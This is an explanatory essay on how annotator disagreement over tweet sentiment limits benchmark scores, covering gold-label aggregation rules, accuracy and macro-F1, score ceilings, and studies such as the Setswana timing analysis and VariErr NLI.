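# How annotator disagreement limits the score a model can reach on tweet sentiment benchmarks

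## Where does the "correct" sentiment of a tweet come from?

Sentiment analysis programs sort text by the attitude it expresses, most often as positive, neutral or negative. Companies use them to learn how customers talk about a product, and social scientists use them to follow public opinion. Researchers have long favoured tweets because they are short, plentiful and public. To test a program, researchers compare its answers with labels that people gave to the same tweets. People often label the same tweet differently, and no program can agree with all of them, so their disagreement limits the score any program can reach.

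### What a benchmark measures

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark used as the reference point for measuring heights (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In machine learning, the reference point is a set of answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem that defines what the model has to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that the model has to identify. The best methods now get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

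Researchers use a model's score on the evaluation set to estimate its expected score, meaning the average it would get on an endless supply of new items of the same kind. The estimate is sound if the model has had no contact with the evaluation items, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

The correct label for an MNIST image is fairly clear, because somebody meant to write a 7 and nearly everyone who looks at it sees a 7. The correct sentiment of a tweet is harder to define. Dataset builders download tweets in bulk and don't ask the writers how they felt, so they can't use the writers' own feelings as labels. Those private feelings aren't quite the target either. For *NEPSEE*, a benchmark of Nepali tweets, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) told annotators to judge the sentiment the writer expresses, and only readers can report what a text expresses to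 them. *Sentiment Analysis* (Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) starts from the usual definition, in which the goal is to recover the author's attitude, but concedes that the standard in practice is the sentiment other people perceive.

### Votes and gold labels

So the benchmark builders recruit annotators, who read items such as tweets and assign each one a label. One annotator's label for one item is called a vote.

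Much of the early work on tweets took place at SemEval, a recurring set of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same language task. For the first round on Twitter, *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, 2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, three cents a task. Five workers read each message, marked the words that carried an opinion, and then chose an overall label. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017) again collected at least five votes per tweet.

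The organisers then reduced the votes to a gold label, the single label that a benchmark treats as correct for an item. The simplest rule gives each tweet the label that more than half of its annotators chose, and rules vary for tweets with no majority label. Reducing votes to one label is still normal practice. For example, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, did this with three votes per tweet for their Setswana dataset.

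A gold label drops a good deal of information, and most published datasets don't show how much. The McGill Twitter dataset is an exception, because Kenyon-Dean and colleagues released all five votes they collected on each of its 7,026 English tweets. They call neutral tweets "objective", and annotators could also choose a fourth label, "complicated". Three of the tweets below come from their paper, and the one about the film *Cloud Atlas* comes from the slides of their talk.

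| Tweet | Positive | Objective | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Members came in today for lunch to learn more about competitive events." | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "Cloud atlas was one interesting movie" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "15 year old with an iPhone X, like DAMN girl" (and so on) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under majority rule, the first three tweets all get the gold label "objective". Readers were unanimous only on the first, since two saw praise in the second and two saw scorn in the third. The fourth has no majority. Presumably the readers who voted negative saw homesickness in it and those who voted positive saw fondness for the cooking, and it's hard to say that either group misread it.

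Annotators often disagree about a tweet's sentiment. All five votes matched for only about a third of the McGill tweets. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets with three annotators each, all three chose the same sentiment for 54.22% of tweets, though three votes are more likely to match than five.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and what guessing earns

Once every tweet has a gold label, scoring is bookkeeping. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label equals the gold label. Suppose a test set holds 100 tweets and a model answers like this:

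| | Model: positive | Model: neutral | Model: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold positive (20 tweets) | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Gold neutral (60 tweets) | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Gold negative (20 tweets) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal holds 15 + 50 + 10 = 75 matches, so accuracy is 0.75. Most of the matches are neutral tweets because there are so many of them. The model correctly labels only half of the negative tweets.

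Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight. For each class it starts from two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's answers for that class that are right: the model says "negative" 15 times and is right 10 times, so precision is 0.67. Recall is the share of the class that the model finds, here 10 of 20, or 0.50. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

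which comes to 0.57 for negative, 0.75 for positive and 0.80 for neutral. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.707.

The name "macro F1" is used for two different formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that some researchers average precision and recall over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In this example that gives 0.711, a trivial difference, but in bad cases the two formulas differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank systems differently.

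A program can score above zero on both metrics without reading the tweets. If it answers "neutral" to all 100, its accuracy is 0.60, but its macro-F1 is only 0.25 because its F1 is 0.75 on neutral and 0 on the other two classes. If it guesses at random in the right proportions (60% neutral, 20% each for the others), it can expect an accuracy of 0.44 and a macro-F1 of one third. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that on a large dataset the macro-F1 of a guesser is at most 1 divided by the number of classes. A guesser's accuracy has no such bound and rises with the size of the biggest class.

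On the English test set of Rosenthal and colleagues, answering "neutral" every time gets an accuracy of 0.483, and four of the 38 competing systems scored lower. The organisers ranked teams by average recall instead, where any constant answer gets 0.333. On the Nepali benchmark, answering "positive" every time gets an accuracy of 0.476 and a macro-F1 of 0.215. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model that Baral and colleagues tested without giving it any training examples, reached a macro-F1 of 0.896.

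The guesser's 0.215 is the right lower end of the scale for interpreting 0.896, but it is doubtful that a perfect 1 is the right upper end.

### Why no model can match everybody

Some people would read the invented tweet "last exam done, going to sleep for a week" as relief, some as a plain report of plans, and some as exhaustion. Suppose that 50% of all potential annotators would label it positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative. These percentages are the tweet's label shares, the proportions of the whole annotator population that would choose each label.

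In real datasets the label shares are unknown. The votes are a small sample, and five votes can differ a lot from the population they come from. Still, five annotators voting independently on the exam tweet will all agree only about once in thirty tries.

A model that reads the tweet has to give one label. "Positive" matches half of the annotators, "neutral" fewer, and "negative" fewer still. A larger model or more training data won't change this, because the annotators who disagreed all read the same words, and those words don't indicate whose label will be used to score the model. A model that also knew who was labeling the tweet could tailor its answer to that person, but that would be a different task, with more information than the text.

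The ceiling is the highest expected score a model can reach from the text alone under a given scoring protocol. The scoring protocol is the rule for what a prediction has to match, such as one random annotator's vote or the majority vote of a panel. The exam tweet therefore has a different ceiling against a random annotator than against a panel's majority. The error floor, which statisticians also call the Bayes error, is 1 minus the ceiling for accuracy. Because the ceiling is an expected score, a model can score above it by chance on a small test set. A benchmark's ceiling is the average over its tweets, and annotators are nearly unanimous on some of them and as divided on others as they are on the exam tweet.

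The formal definition of expected error already has room for all this. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it as

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right],$$

where *f* is the model, *X* the item, *Y* its label and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. Both *X* and *Y* are random. For a handwritten digit *Y* is practically settled once you know *X*. For the exam tweet you can know *X* to the last comma and *Y* is still positive half the time, and something else the other half. The randomness that remains in *Y* is where the error floor comes from.

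Nakov and colleagues had a related problem in 2013. They wanted labels for single phrases as well as whole messages, and made the phrase labels by combining the markings of all five workers. They then checked how well individual workers matched the combined result. Even when they took the best worker for each sentence, accuracy on the Twitter test set averaged 90.9%. This is a bound for single workers, and a model doesn't have to behave like one, so it is not a ceiling in the sense above. But the organisers could see from it that they could not expect perfect scores.

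### Two ideas of being correct

When a model labels a tweet "positive" and the annotator voted "neutral", which of them is wrong, if either, depends on what the votes are evidence of.

On one view every tweet has a true label that nobody can see directly, and annotators report it with errors. The idea has a long history outside language research. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with patient records, where the true answer to a question about the patient may be unavailable and the observers who record it make errors. Their procedure starts from a provisional guess at each true answer, estimates every observer's error rates from those guesses, uses the rates to improve the guesses, and goes round until the numbers settle. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the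 basic assumption as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt},$$

where *Y* is the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, μ is the item's true label and ε is the error.

For the exam tweet, this means that one label is right and at least half of the annotators got it wrong. The right label could be "neutral" rather than "positive", in which case 70% of them were mistaken, and the votes on this tweet alone can't rule that out. Inferring the right label from the votes requires assuming that annotators are usually right.

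On the other view there is nothing behind the votes for them to be wrong about, and to be correct is to match what people say. Chew and colleagues express this by giving each annotator a truth of their own,

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

a shared reading of the item plus that person's stable departure from it. They name sentiment, along with toxicity and political stance, as a task where this version fits better. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, argue more broadly that in many language tasks more than one answer is correct, and that gold labels are an idealization.

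The first view clearly fits some tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) gives the example of counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. If two people disagree, one of them has probably miscounted. The exam tweet and the tweet about the family's cooking seem different.

If the benchmark scores a model against one random annotator, "positive" earns half the credit on the exam tweet on average under either view. The views differ on whether that ceiling can be raised. If there is a hidden truth, the model may have been right every time and lost credit only because some labels were wrong, so careful annotators or better instructions would raise the ceiling. If there isn't, more votes would only measure the 50/30/20 split more precisely, and a better model couldn't score any higher.

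Two annotators independently labelled the same Nepali sentences, and of the 1,934 that the first called positive, the second called 906 neutral. Either one of them was wrong in each of these cases, or two competent readers draw the line between neutral and positive in different places. Baral and colleagues worry that a high score against one annotator's labels can show agreement with that person but not with other readers. They therefore kept only the sentences to which both annotators gave the same polarity, which they acknowledge made the benchmark easier than the full set would have been.

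Real votes probably include both plausible differences in judgement and plain errors. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, stress that both can occur in the same dataset, and that researchers often use circular reasoning to tell them apart. Researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then excuse the disagreement because the task is subjective. Asking annotators to review their own labels can avoid this circularity. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset whose annotators did this after two months, which separates the votes people stand by from those they would take back. However, that dataset was about whether one sentence follows from another, so their placing of sentiment under the second view rests on argument and not on this experiment.

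## Why do people disagree about the sentiment of a tweet?

### Unclear tweets and unclear questions

A tweet can express two feelings at once. One tweet in the McGill data said the iPhone 6s was "so big and hard to use but I still like it". Kenyon-Dean and colleagues found that this was the only tweet in the dataset that all five annotators labelled "complicated", and only 13 tweets got four or more votes for that label. Annotators mostly chose another label instead, so unclear tweets tended to produce disagreement. No label had a majority for 553 tweets, about 8% of the total. When the researchers tried screening annotators with test questions whose right answer was "complicated", their best annotators protested.

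Sarcasm can make a tweet both positive and negative. Mohammad points out in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* that someone who mocks a politician may be enjoying it while disliking the politician. Either label is then defensible. Readers may also miss the sarcasm. The invented tweet "love how fast my bank answers the phone" could be praise or a sarcastic complaint, and a reader can't hear the tone of voice that would make the meaning clear.

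People often disagree about a tweet because they can't see the conversation around it. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five people judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive, and about 28% of the tweets split three to two. One of these began "Won't work. Gangs will terrorize the city." It is evidently a reply, but the annotators couldn't see what it was replying to. Rhetorical questions were also common among the split tweets. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the splits, because the researchers hid a tweet with a known answer in every group of five, threw out the group if the worker got it wrong, and dropped workers who scored below 70%. The study asked about offence, not sentiment, but sentiment annotators lack the same context.

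Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Mohammad notes that researchers often just ask whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. An annotator could take this to mean the writer's mood, the writer's attitude to some target, or whether the event is good or bad. "The war has created millions of refugees" doesn't reveal the writer's mood, but the event is bad. "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" is good news only for some readers.

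Mohammad proposes asking annotators what kind of language the speaker is using, with a separate option for sarcasm. A German fan should then label the football tweet positive because of the "Yay!". Mohammad warns that long instructions can backfire, since annotators may not follow the subtleties. The questionnaire also tells annotators to choose the answer most people would agree with, even if they read the sentence differently. I expect this to raise agreement, but partly because annotators would be predicting each other's readings instead of reporting their own.

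Researchers could ask annotators to label only what the writer felt, but readers are poor at identifying it. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 28 categories (27 emotions plus neutral) each of their own posts expressed. Six strangers then labelled each post. The majority vote of three strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached a macro-F1 of 0.32 against the writers' own labels. Strangers who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits reached 0.28. Low scores are unsurprising with 28 categories, and three sentiment labels would be easier.

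### Differences between readers

Two annotators can understand a tweet the same way and still draw the line between neutral and negative in different places. Film reviews make such habits visible because the writers publish their own ratings. Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015), in *The Rating Game*, asked readers to infer a writer's rating, from 1 to 10, from the text alone. The readers' average was at most one step off in 80% of cases and more than two steps off in slightly over 5%. The readers also used the ends of the scale much less than the writers did.

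Borgholt and colleagues suspect that the readers chose cautious ratings. On test questions, an answer within two steps of the writer's rating counted as correct, and readers who failed too many of these questions lost the job. Under that rule, a reader who thinks a review could be anything from a 6 to a 10 does best by answering 8, even if 10 seems most likely.

Evidence on whether demographic groups rate text differently is mixed. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of hateful and offensive posts with a model that gave every annotator a personal baseline. In the two datasets they compared in full, no annotator trait, such as age, gender or politics, had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think this may be because it had no personal baselines. They did find that some groups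 reacted differently to particular features of the text. For instance, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones.

Most readers seem fairly sure of their own answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose several labels at once. They chose only one in 83% of responses, so differences between people, rather than individual hesitation, caused much of the variation. This might not hold for sentiment, though the McGill annotators' reluctance to use "complicated" is consistent with that pattern.

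### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Annotators also get tired, and their standards can drift. Most datasets don't record when each vote was cast, so researchers can't check for this. Abdulmumin and colleagues kept a timestamp for every vote in their dataset of tweets in Setswana, a Bantu language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana.

Their annotators were three undergraduates studying African languages, all native speakers. They practised on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements between two rounds, and then labelled seven batches of 500. They could label a tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The researchers state that each student worked independently and could not see the others' labels.

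Overall agreement was 0.76 on free-marginal kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. By convention, 0.75 or more counts as excellent. But agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop between the fourth (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

Comparing every pair of annotators on every tweet, the researchers found 1,448 conflicts between negative and neutral labels and 420 between positive and neutral, the next most common kind. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event is neutral, and explicit evaluation makes it negative. Abdulmumin and colleagues explain that this rule is hard to apply because Setswana political commentary often relies on indirect or ironic phrasing.

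The researchers then looked for causes of the decline in agreement. Annotation speed and tweet length explained almost none of it. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest jump in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement was steady. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. Agreement was also the same (0.757) whether or not language-identification software ranked Setswana as the tweet's most likely language.

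One proposed sign of annotator fatigue is "autopilot", meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the students. This is not strong evidence of fatigue, because the final dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and an attentive annotator labelling that mix in random order would produce runs averaging 1.6. A rise to 1.9 could mean inattention, but it could also mean that later batches had more tweets of one kind or that a student had started to favour one label.

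The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last vote on a tweet.

| Time between first and last vote | Tweets | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

### What could produce a kappa of 0.98?

A kappa of 0.98 means that the three students were unanimous on about 98% of those 901 tweets. *Mawqif-XT* also had three annotators for each of its Arabic tweets, and they were unanimous on 54% of them.

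Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and standards for borderline cases. That could explain some of the gap, but three well-rested people can still read irony differently. If the line between negative and neutral is as ambiguous in Setswana as they say, labeling close together in time probably doesn't explain why nearly all of the disagreement vanished.

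The students may also have influenced each other. The software hid their labels from one another, but they studied at the same institution and could have sat together and talked. The timestamps make me think this is fairly likely. At 10 or 20 seconds per tweet, all three votes could land within a minute only if the students stayed within a few tweets of each other. If they had only started together, they would have drifted apart. When each person's time per tweet varies by about ten seconds, two people will typically be three or four minutes apart by the end of a batch of 500, even without breaks. That would have put many tweets in the row for 1 to 60 minutes, which has only 120. The students seem to have kept pace with each other on purpose or with some help from the software, and the paper's description of them as working asynchronously doesn't fit these tweets well.

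The average time span also differed between batches, from under a day in the first two to over 20 days in the seventh. The tweets with short spans therefore probably came mostly from early batches, when the students' training was fresh and their university deadlines were further off. The researchers don't make the obvious check of comparing short and long spans within one batch. They have released the timestamps, so others could do this, and could also check whether one student's vote regularly came a few seconds after another's.

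The researchers can infer that agreement fell over the campaign and that simultaneous votes agreed far more often, but not that simultaneity improved the labels. They recommend shared online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets in real time. If the students had been conferring, such sessions would raise kappa by making the votes less independent, and the labels might be no better. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), on video labelling, makes the general point that agreement can rise because there is less arbitrary noise or because meaningful variation is lost.

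I'm also sceptical of the conclusion that the content of the tweets wasn't the problem, because it is based on tweet length and language identification, and neither measures how ambiguous a tweet is.

### Separating error from variation

An annotation error is a vote that the annotator would withdraw on a careful second look. Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, proposed the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for disagreement that is genuine, subjective, or possible because several views are plausible. Someone who clicked "negative" on the exam tweet by accident made an error, but someone who chose it because they read exhaustion in the tweet did not. The two votes look identical in a table, so researchers need more information to tell them apart.

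The simplest way to estimate how much disagreement comes from mistakes is to have the same person label the same tweet again later, as a Twitter study in 13 languages did. If the label changes, a stable difference between people can't be the reason. But the person may have made a slip on either occasion, or the tweet may be so close between two labels that the person could choose either. Relabelling also misses mistakes that a person makes consistently, such as misunderstanding the instructions.

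In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether the first sentence makes the second one true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation for it.

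In one pair of sentences, the first puts the price of a newspaper preprint as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second reads "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. In the second round, the annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction rejected their own reasoning, so only neutral remained valid. However, two of the other three annotators thought the explanation for contradiction made sense, so contradiction would have been valid under a rule based on peers' opinions.

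The annotators stood by 1,712 of the 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Counting each label once per sentence pair, the 500 pairs went from 878 labels to 749. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Some of that rise may have come from persuasion, because people reviewed their own labels alongside everyone else's arguments. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, though an unpopular reading isn't necessarily an error.

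The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to reduce this work by having language models write and score the explanations. The models explained almost every possible label, about three per sentence pair, compared with 1.76 for the humans. Discarding the low-scoring explanations generally brought the mix of labels closer to the votes of 100 crowdworkers. This may be a useful filter, but a model can only predict whether a particular person would take back a particular vote.

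### Splitting the variance

Statistical models can spread the disagreement over several sources at once. Chew and colleagues break the error term ε from their basic equation into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here β is the difficulty of item *j*, ρ is a lasting trait of annotator *i*, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ is the effect of a temporary problem on occasion *t*, such as distraction. If the true label can differ between annotators, there is also a term δ for annotator *i*'s stable reading of item *j*.

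In an ordinary sentiment dataset, such as the Setswana data, each person labels a tweet only once, so δ and σ can't be distinguished. Chew and colleagues therefore used the VariErr data and fitted three models. The first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, and the second if its own annotator later rejected it. The third predicted whether an annotator, acting as judge in the second round, would accept a given label. The table gives the spread they estimated for each source, as a standard deviation in log-odds.

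| Source of variation | Label differs from consensus | Annotator rejects own label | Judge accepts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Occasion | 0.22 | – | – |
| Judge | – | – | 1.08 |
| Pairing of annotator and judge | – | – | 0.48 |

With a spread of 0.74, an item one standard deviation harder than average has about twice the odds of an error. With a spread of 1.19 it has more than three times the odds, and with a spread of 0.05 the odds barely change. So departures from the consensus depended mostly on the item, while withdrawn labels depended almost entirely on the annotator.

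Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus in one error model, but in the other, annotators were less likely to withdraw their labels on them (an odds ratio of 0.68). People apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed. The factor of nine is partly circular because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves. Sentence length and word overlap predicted almost nothing in either model, which is another reason not to conclude much from tweet length in the Setswana study.

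Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth, but I think the evidence is more mixed. By their own test, individual truths should make the spread for annotators and for pairings much larger than the spread for items. In the model of judges' decisions, the spread was 0.13 for annotators and 0.48 for pairings, against 0.97 for items. The large spread for judges could simply mean that some people are stricter than others. The pairings include people judging their own labels, which may account for some of the 0.48, and all the estimates for people rest on four annotators. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators could align consistently because they share a shortcut or training, which needn't mean that each has a truth of their own.

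### What better annotation can fix

Clearer guidelines, rest breaks and second looks reduce error. Suppose that half of the 20% who would label the exam tweet negative had misread it, and would switch to positive after a second look. The label shares would go from 50/30/20 to 60/30/10, and the ceiling against one random annotator would rise from 50% to 60%. More care would not raise it further, because the remaining 40% did not misread the tweet and would keep their labels.

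The VariErr annotators gave 878 labels to 500 sentence pairs, 378 more than if each pair had one valid label. On a second look, they removed 129 labels, about a third of the excess. The proportion could be quite different for tweets, because these annotators were trained and the researchers drew the sentence pairs from a collection known for disagreement. Nobody seems to have run the procedure on sentiment.

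Benchmark builders can also get more agreement by narrowing the question, for example by ruling that every factual report is neutral. If annotators follow the rule, many of the splits between negative and neutral should disappear. Some annotators will still find a report upsetting, but their labels will no longer reflect that.

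## How do several votes become one label, and what happens to split decisions?

Even careful annotators with clear instructions disagree on some tweets, but most benchmarks need exactly one gold label per tweet. Benchmark builders therefore need a rule for combining votes and another for tweets where the first doesn't produce a label. These rules determine which tweets stay in the benchmark and how they are labeled, so they also affect model scores.

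### Three votes on the exam tweet

The exam tweet had label shares of 50% positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative. Suppose a benchmark builder draws three annotators at random and they vote independently. The chance that all three agree is

$$0.5^3 + 0.3^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.125 + 0.027 + 0.008 = 0.16.$$

In a full split, each label gets one vote. The three votes can come in six orders, so the chance of a full split is 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18. The remaining 66% of draws are two-to-one votes.

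"Positive" wins a majority if all three annotators choose it (0.125) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.375), for a total of 50%. "Neutral" wins 21.6% of the time and "negative" 10.4%, or 32% together. In the remaining 18% of cases, the three annotators all choose different labels and no label gets a majority.

One random annotator would also have chosen "positive" half the time. Five votes don't help either. The chance of a positive majority is still 50%, while the chance of a majority for another label falls to 22% and the chance of no majority rises to 28%. Extra votes do help when more than half of the population favours one label. If the shares were 70/20/10, a majority would choose the leading label in 78% of three-vote samples and 84% of five-vote samples. On a tweet as divided as the exam tweet, the gold label depends heavily on which annotators saw it.

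### Majorities, thresholds and unanimity

In SemEval's first Twitter round, Nakov and colleagues chose labels by majority vote and discarded any message whose votes were tied. Workers tended to mix up "objective" and "neutral", so the organisers merged the two labels to save some of the tied messages.

*SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 50% of tweets were lost in earlier years because they had no majority label. Missing majorities seem unlikely to explain the whole loss if each tweet got five independent votes on three labels. Those votes leave no majority only when they split two-two-one, which would happen to just 37% of tweets even if every worker guessed at random. Some of the loss may have occurred because workers originally had four labels, which makes splits more common, and because the organisers also rejected work that looked like spam.

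Other dataset builders have required unanimous votes. To avoid noisy data, STS-Gold, which Saif, Fernandez and colleagues introduced in 2013 in *Evaluation datasets for Twitter sentiment analysis*, kept a tweet only if all three annotators gave it the same label. This removed 794 of 3,000 tweets (26.5%). The exam tweet would pass this rule in 16% of draws, and in about a fifth of those its label would be neutral or negative.

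The best-known case of a threshold is the Obama–McCain debate dataset, which contains tweets from the first presidential debate of 2008. It includes the individual votes, so researchers could choose their own rule for combining them. Most dropped every tweet on which fewer than two thirds of the votes matched, which removed 1,087 of 3,238 tweets (33.6%) by Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' count. *Twitter Polarity Classification with Label Propagation over Lexical Links* (Speriosu, Sudan and colleagues, 2011) required at least three votes, with more than half positive or more than half negative, and kept 1,898 of 3,269 tweets. Annotators agreed that some of the dropped tweets were mixed or off topic, so not all of that loss was due to disagreement. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016), on whether tweets support or oppose a target, used a threshold of 60% of the votes.

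Taking the most common label is a looser rule than requiring a majority, but the two rarely give different results. With five votes on three labels, a tweet without a majority always has two labels tied on two votes each. With four labels, the votes can also split two-one-one-one, and the label with two votes wins. The McGill dataset has four labels, and only 129 of its 553 tweets without a majority had a single most common label.

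Dataset builders can also make ties impossible. *Arabic Language Sentiment Analysis on Health Services* (2017) gave three annotators only two options, positive and negative, so one label always had a majority. But annotators then can't label a factual tweet neutral and have to guess which way it leans, which turns disagreement about neutrality into disagreement about polarity.

### Averaging

SemEval changed its rule when it moved to a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. People match less often on five labels than on three, so discarding would have cost even more. The organisers settled on a procedure with two steps in 2016, and Rosenthal and colleagues kept it for 2017:

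1. If three of the five annotators gave the same label, that label is the gold label.
2. If not, code the labels as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, take the average, and round it to a whole number. The cut-offs for rounding are ±0.4 and ±1.4 instead of the usual ±0.5 and ±1.5, because averages tend towards the middle of the scale.

In the 2016 test set of 20,632 tweets, 2,760 had five matching votes and another 9,944 had a majority. The other 7,928, or 38%, got their gold label from an average of the votes.

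The adjusted cut-offs make little difference when there are exactly five votes. The average is a multiple of 0.2, so moving the lower cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 affects only an average of exactly 0.4. The upper cut-off has no effect, because without three matching votes the highest possible total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, an average of 1.2, which rounds to 1. So a tweet is labeled "strongly positive" only if at least three people chose that label.

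Averaging works well when the votes are neighbours. If two people choose "strongly positive", two choose "positive" and one chooses "neutral", the result is "positive", and discarding the tweet would have wasted it. It works badly when the votes are far apart. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues give the example of two votes for "strongly negative", two for "strongly positive" and one for "neutral":

$$\frac{-2 - 2 + 2 + 2 + 0}{5} = 0.$$

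The gold label is "neutral", although four of the five readers saw strong feeling in the tweet. In the benchmark, the tweet counts the same as one about a club meeting that all five readers called neutral.

Averaging can also overrule a majority that appears when the five labels are merged into three. Suppose the votes are strongly positive, positive, positive, strongly negative and strongly negative. Three of the five readers think the tweet is positive, but no single label has three votes, and the average is 0, which means neutral. A model that answers "positive" matches most of the readers but is marked wrong.

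### Arbitrators and defaults

Another option is to send split votes to an independent arbitrator. In *Challenges of Evaluating Sentiment Analysis Tools on Social Media*, Maynard and Bontcheva (2016) collected three votes on each of 600 tweets about Earth Hour. They used the majority label, and the arbitrator decided when all three votes differed, which happened for only four tweets.

The arbitrator for *Mawqif-XT* had far more influence. This fourth annotator reviewed the votes whenever the first three disagreed and assigned the final label. The first three disagreed about the sentiment of 456 of the 996 tweets, so one person decided nearly half of the gold labels. All three chose different labels for only about 60 of these tweets. On the rest, two annotators agreed, and the arbitrator could overrule them.

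Maynard and Bontcheva's results suggest that a single person's labels can inflate a system's score. Their sentiment program, ClimaPinion, was right on 86.8% of a smaller set of Earth Hour tweets from the year before, which its developer had personally labelled, but on only 66.3% of the tweets with three annotators. Part of the gap probably arose because the developer's judgments shaped both the program and the labels. That can't easily explain all of it, because an unrelated program, DIVINE, also fell, from 79.8% to 60.0%.

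A builder could instead label every full split "neutral", on the theory that the votes cancel out. Averaging on a three-point scale gives the same result, since one positive, one neutral and one negative vote average to zero. Maynard and Bontcheva applied a similar rule earlier by telling annotators to choose "neutral" if they weren't sure about a tweet's polarity, which may be one reason they had so few full splits.

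Both versions of the default mix uncertain tweets with plainly factual ones. The neutral label already covers several kinds of tweet. In *A Multi-View Sentiment Corpus* (Nozza, Fersini and Messina, 2017), for example, it includes opinions that mix praise and blame, such as a tweet that likes a film and insults its star. The three annotators applied the label to 3.8%, 14.6% and 13.1% of the same 3,000 tweets. In *Mawqif-XT*, about two thirds of the sentiment disagreements were between neutral and one of the other two labels.

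The table shows what these rules do to the exam tweet when three annotators vote on it. It assumes that an arbitrator reads tweets like any other annotator.

| Rule | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only unanimous tweets | 12.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 84.0% |
| Majority, discard full splits | 50.0% | 21.6% | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| Majority, full splits become neutral | 50.0% | 39.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
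| Majority, arbitrator settles full splits | 59.0% | 27.0% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Arbitrator settles every disagreement | 54.5% | 27.9% | 17.6% | 0% |

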